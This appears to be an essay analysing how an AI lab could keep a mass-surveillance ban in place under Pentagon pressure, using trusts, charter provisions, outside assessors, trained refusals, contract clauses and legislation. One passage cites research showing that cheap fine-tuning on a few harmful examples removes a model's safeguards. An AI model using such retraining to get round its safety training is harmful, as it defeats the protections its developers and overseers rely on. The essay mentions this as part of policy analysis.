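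Each kind of AI commitment most resembles a different case. The demands on Yahoo and Apple are closest to an "all lawful uses" term, because officials wanted a product to do something its maker opposed. The ZTE settlement is nearer to a promise of outside audits, although ZTE had admitted a crime and no AI company admitted one by signing the White House accord. The law firms are the best guide to threats like Hegseth's, since officials tried to pressure them through their clients and trial judges found that the orders violated the Constitution. They are also the most recent case, and their oldest promise is less than two years old.

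## Writing a commitment that can withstand pressure

An AI company that expects a threat can use money and outside supervision to bind itself, much as the US government used them to bind ZTE. The aim is to put a commitment partly outside the company's control before any official asks the company to back down.

Suppose a lab supplies the Pentagon and wants to keep a ban on using its model for mass surveillance of Americans. Officials might let its contract lapse, designate the lab a supply-chain risk, or try to force it to drop the ban.

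### Giving up the power to concede

Flexibility can be a weakness in bargaining, as Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

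The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third person a small sum to release the buyer. The third person should take it, because he wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling imagined institutions that would hold many such commitments and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

If a lab's chief executive has no authority to delete the surveillance ban, officials cannot pressure her into deleting it within days. But this helps only if they know about the limit on her authority before they threaten her. If they have already staked their reputations on getting the ban removed, they will punish the lab, and it cannot stop the punishment by giving in.

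### Putting money at stake

In "Credible Commitments" (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied how a company can make a promise believable by posting a hostage, something valuable that it loses if it breaks its word. He warned that a holder who wants to keep the hostage has a reason to invent a breach, so the best hostage is worth a lot to the company and little to the holder.

A lab could put money into a trust that returns some of it each year while the lab's surveillance ban stands and gives the rest to charity if the lab drops the ban. Suppose the lab values the ban at 200 and has an even chance of losing 600 if it refuses to drop it. Without the trust, it would lose 200 by conceding and an expected 300 by refusing, so it would concede. With 120 in the trust, it would lose 320 by conceding, so it would refuse.

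The posted money helps the lab only if it also discourages the official from punishing a refusal. If he is as likely to punish as before, the lab has committed itself to an expected loss of 300 when it could have lost only 200 by giving in. Refusing costs less than 200 only if the chance of punishment falls below one third. An official can also respond by threatening a worse punishment.

The amount a lab forfeits for breaking its commitment would have to be large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so forfeiting a few million dollars would not affect its decision. The lab should transfer the money to the trust at the start, because American courts generally won't enforce a contractual penalty far above the likely harm from a breach. The trust has to keep the money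 even when a threat caused the breach, because an exception for coercion would return it in exactly the case the lab was worried about.

A cheaper option is for the lab to use its contracts with private customers, which could let them leave with a refund if the lab lets anyone use its AI for mass surveillance. However, these customers might never learn that a classified contract had been changed to allow it.

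### Anthropic's charter and trust

Anthropic has given some power over the company to people with no financial stake in it. It is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), that purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The charter makes it harder for investors to sue directors who turn down Pentagon revenue, but it does not require the directors to keep any particular restriction. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the two, so the people monitored under a surveillance programme would have no claim. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough to sue.

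The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they can elect and remove a growing share of the company's directors and must receive notice of actions that could significantly change it. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, a drug-company executive, joined.

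None of these powers lets the trustees vote on a contract or a usage policy. Trustees who disliked a concession could replace the directors who approved it, but probably not before a three-day ultimatum ran out. A supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the company and some groups of stockholders can enforce the trust agreement.

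The planned share sale would give Anthropic's seven founders more control of the company. They would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Those votes apply to general shareholder matters, while the Trust still elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left. Any threat to Anthropic puts a great deal of the founders' money at risk, though they also led the company when it refused Hegseth.

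Amodei therefore could not have told Hegseth that the Trust prevented him from signing. To be able to say that, a lab would have to write the surveillance ban into its charter and require the trustees' consent to any change. Officials could then pressure the trustees. Anthropic's first five trustees included Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. A lab could choose only trustees with no federal clients or security clearances, but that would exclude people who understand national security.

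### Outside assessors who can publish

An outside assessor makes it harder for a company to give in to pressure quietly. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited assessors into their offices in autumn 2026, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's, and mentioned the company's pledge under the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

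On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four published detailed terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
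| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected evaluations for six weeks; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and records for four months |
| Limits on publishing | No veto; redactions in agreed categories | Redactions of non-public information; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
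| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms are tighter. In September, Sam Altman promised employee-level access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Safety researchers say in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but credits OpenAI for choosing credible assessors when nobody forced it to. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings.

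According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a flaw that hackers could use, but it makes less sense for a broken promise, which a company could quietly repair before anyone heard of it.

METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction rights matter. The evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic removed nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although the older terms covering that review allowed a veto. That review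 relied on a single company report, so it had less confidential information to disclose.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because the science of losing control of AI is young and companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could cleanly check. A surveillance ban is easier to check. An assessor could read the contract to see whether the ban is still there, or test whether the model still refuses to build profiles of Americans.

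But the assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic cover the models and the companies' own safety work, not what military customers do. To check the ban, an assessor would need a wider remit and security clearances that the government could withdraw. METR's team, which Anthropic compares to resident bank examiners, lacks their legal authority and has only an agreement with the company it examines.

### Joint commitments and antitrust

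If every capable lab kept the surveillance ban, the Pentagon could not replace a lab that refused to drop it. But if the labs agreed to keep the ban, they would have to avoid breaking the rule against group boycotts, which Washington's defence lawyers were found to have broken in 1990.

A good motive is not a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous. The injured customer here would be the United States, which can sue for three times its losses.

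Labs can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan on antitrust grounds. But the department belongs to the same administration as the Pentagon, and a favourable answer would not bind it permanently. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence, but only for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Both routes might work for a White House plan on testing, but they are unlikely to work for a joint refusal of a Pentagon demand.

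A published technical standard is legally safer than an agreement among labs about what to sell. Several labs could help write a common test of whether a model will profile thousands of people, publish their own results, and each decide alone what to sell. A lab could still drop its ban on such profiling without breaking an agreement, but customers would see its test results change. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow development alone and wants the whole industry to act. For a company with that view, the legal limits on cooperation are a serious obstacle.

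### Limits in the model and its delivery

A lab can train its model to refuse to assemble profiles of Americans. Removing that refusal takes further training and testing, so nobody can reverse it just by signing a document. A chief executive given a three-day ultimatum can truthfully answer that the lab cannot remove it in time.

The refusal is less secure if the customer can retrain the model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to break its safeguards. A lab that wants the refusal to last has to prevent the customer from doing such training.

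A filter that the lab runs in the cloud is more precise, since engineers can adjust it when it blocks harmless work. But they can also switch it off in an afternoon, so it gives less protection against an ultimatum.

Each time the lab moves a limit from the contract into the model, it also makes it easier for officials to defend a designation in court, as long as the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Claude's trained refusals stands. The lab can reduce this risk by listing the refusals openly and letting the Pentagon test them before deployment. Openness may not help under section 4713, because the majority said motive was irrelevant, but it would make a claim of sabotage less plausible under section 3252.

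### Turning the limit into law

A law against mass surveillance would change the lab's negotiations with the government more than any commitment the lab could write. The lab could accept an "all lawful uses" term and still keep its limit, because mass surveillance would no longer be lawful. Rivals would have the same limit, so the lab would not lose business to them by refusing.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human approval. By the end of April, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199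 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

Congress could also narrow the power to designate suppliers. The D.C. Circuit reads section 4713 to cover openly stated restrictions, but the section would no longer cover them if Congress limited it to a person who "maliciously" manipulates a product. Officials could still decline to renew a contract.

A statute is slow to pass, and the lab cannot control what goes into it. Secret reinterpretation could also weaken a statute, as it could OpenAI's contract.

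### Drafting the contract

Until Congress acts, the lab has to rely partly on the contract. It should put the ban in the negotiated text, because standard government clauses such as the GSA's can override a supplier's separate usage policy. A workable version might read:

> The Customer will not use the Model to combine location, browsing, purchase or communications records into profiles of more than 100 US persons in any 30-day period, counting all the Customer's components together. This applies whether or not the Customer intended to collect the records and whether or not the law permits it. It does not apply to the Customer's own personnel records or to a person named in a court order.

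The wording covers data that is bought or collected by accident, and officials can't avoid it by dividing the work among offices. The limit of 100 is arbitrary, but both sides can tell when someone has crossed it. The exception for personnel records lets the Pentagon manage its own staff's data.

The contract also needs a way to settle disputes. It could name a retired judge with a security clearance, who would rule within ten days. Federal agencies may accept binding arbitration only under guidance that the agency head has issued after consulting the attorney general, so the Pentagon might offer a non-binding ruling instead. The lab could still show that ruling to a court, which would be better than offering only its own opinion. The judge should review disputed uses after they happen, so that commanders don't have to call a supplier during an operation.

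References to a law should specify its version by date. The contract could define "US person" as the surveillance statute did on the day of signing, and add that later rules can tighten the ban but not loosen it. The parties could also attach the government's current legal interpretation, which would make a quiet reinterpretation easier to prove.

A notice clause would slow an ultimatum. Any change to the ban could take effect only 90 days after both parties had told the lab's trustees and the congressional defence committees. But the parties could agree to delete this clause too, since they can nearly always amend their own contract. The delay is secure only if removing it requires someone else's consent, which is why a charter provision and a contract clause work better together.

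Finally, the lab should promise an orderly exit. It could agree to keep serving the Pentagon for six months after either side ends the contract, help with the move to another supplier, and give up any means of switching off a deployed model. The lab would have to support a customer it had fallen out with, but it would have a stronger argument against a designation, because officials must first rule out milder measures and a guaranteed handover is an obvious one.

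### The surveillance ban under each threat

| Device | Non-renewal | Designation | Compulsion | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in trust | Ban holds if the money outweighs the contract | Ban holds only against a modest threat | Little help | The lab, by accepting the loss |
| Charter provision needing trustees' consent | Ban holds, contract goes | Managers cannot give in quickly, but the company still suffers | Little help, because a valid order binds the whole company | Stockholders, by supermajority |
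| Outside assessor | Exposes a quiet concession | Exposes a quiet concession | Exposes an order unless it is secret | The lab, or officials who withdraw clearances |
| Joint commitment | Strong if all capable labs join | Makes punishment costly for the Pentagon | Little help | Any lab that leaves, or antitrust enforcers |
| Trained refusal | Ban holds, contract goes | Strengthens the government's legal case | Strong, since officials may lack power to order retraining | Anyone able to retrain the model |
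| Filter run by the lab | Ban holds, contract goes | Strengthens the government's legal case | Weaker, because the lab can easily switch it off | The lab |
| Contract clause with an orderly exit | Ban ends with the contract | Offers a milder measure | Some help, as an established term of sale | Both parties, by amendment |
| Federal law against the use | Removes the demand | Removes the demand | Removes the demand | Congress, or government lawyers who reinterpret it |

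A single lab that cannot wait for Congress would probably do best to combine a charter provision, a publicly listed refusal in the model, and a contract with an orderly exit. The charter provision keeps the lab from signing in a hurry, the refusal is hard to remove by order, and the exit weakens the case for a designation. The lab would still have to survive losing its Pentagon business.

This combination protects the lab's promise better than it protects Americans from surveillance. If the Pentagon lets the contract lapse and buys from a rival, the lab has kept its word, but the surveillance can still go ahead. Only a law, or a joint commitment by every capable supplier, would prevent that.

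### Whether companies should bind an elected government

Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Making a company's limits harder to change seems to worsen this lack of public accountability, because it moves power to trustees who choose their own successors or founders who hold a permanent majority. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that the most important decisions about AI in war and surveillance are being made in contract negotiations instead of legislatures.

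However, a supplier that refuses to sell something does not govern anyone. The Pentagon can buy from another company, as it did in 2026, or ask Congress for new powers. This argument is weaker when one lab is far ahead of the others, and weakest when all the capable labs have agreed to refuse. A joint commitment therefore gives the most protection but also raises the most serious democratic objection.

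The lab can meet much of the objection by letting Congress override the ban. The contract could end the ban if Congress later passes a law that expressly authorises the kind of profiling the ban forbids. A new memorandum from the defense secretary or a new interpretation of an old statute would not be enough. Hegseth's supporters could answer that the company would usually get its way, because Congress rarely acts. But an "all lawful uses" term similarly favours the executive, which gets its way until Congress acts.

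### Promises that lock in a mistake

A ban that made sense in 2026 might later do harm. After a biological attack, for example, health officials might need to combine the location records of thousands of people to find who had been exposed. A lab that had made its ban impossible to change would have to refuse to help or break its own rules.

An expiry date is the simplest protection. The lab could adopt the ban for three years and require a new decision after that, though officials would then know when to apply pressure. An emergency exception is more flexible. It should require a court's approval, so that the official who wants to use the model cannot declare the emergency himself, and it should end after two weeks and require a public report. For other changes, the lab could borrow a rule from Anthropic's Trust, where the majority needed to alter it rises over time, on the theory that people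 correct most design errors early.

Officials can use all of these devices to entrench the removal of a safeguard. The irrevocable licence in the GSA's March draft was one attempt. A government could also demand a deposit that the lab would forfeit if it restored a surveillance filter, or place its own inspectors in the company to check that no refusals had come back. Escrow works as well for a harmful promise as for a good one. Trustees with a public purpose are a little safer, because they can refuse to approve a promise that conflicts with that purpose. A lab that has to give way should therefore insist that the concession expire on a set date, and keep it out of the charter.
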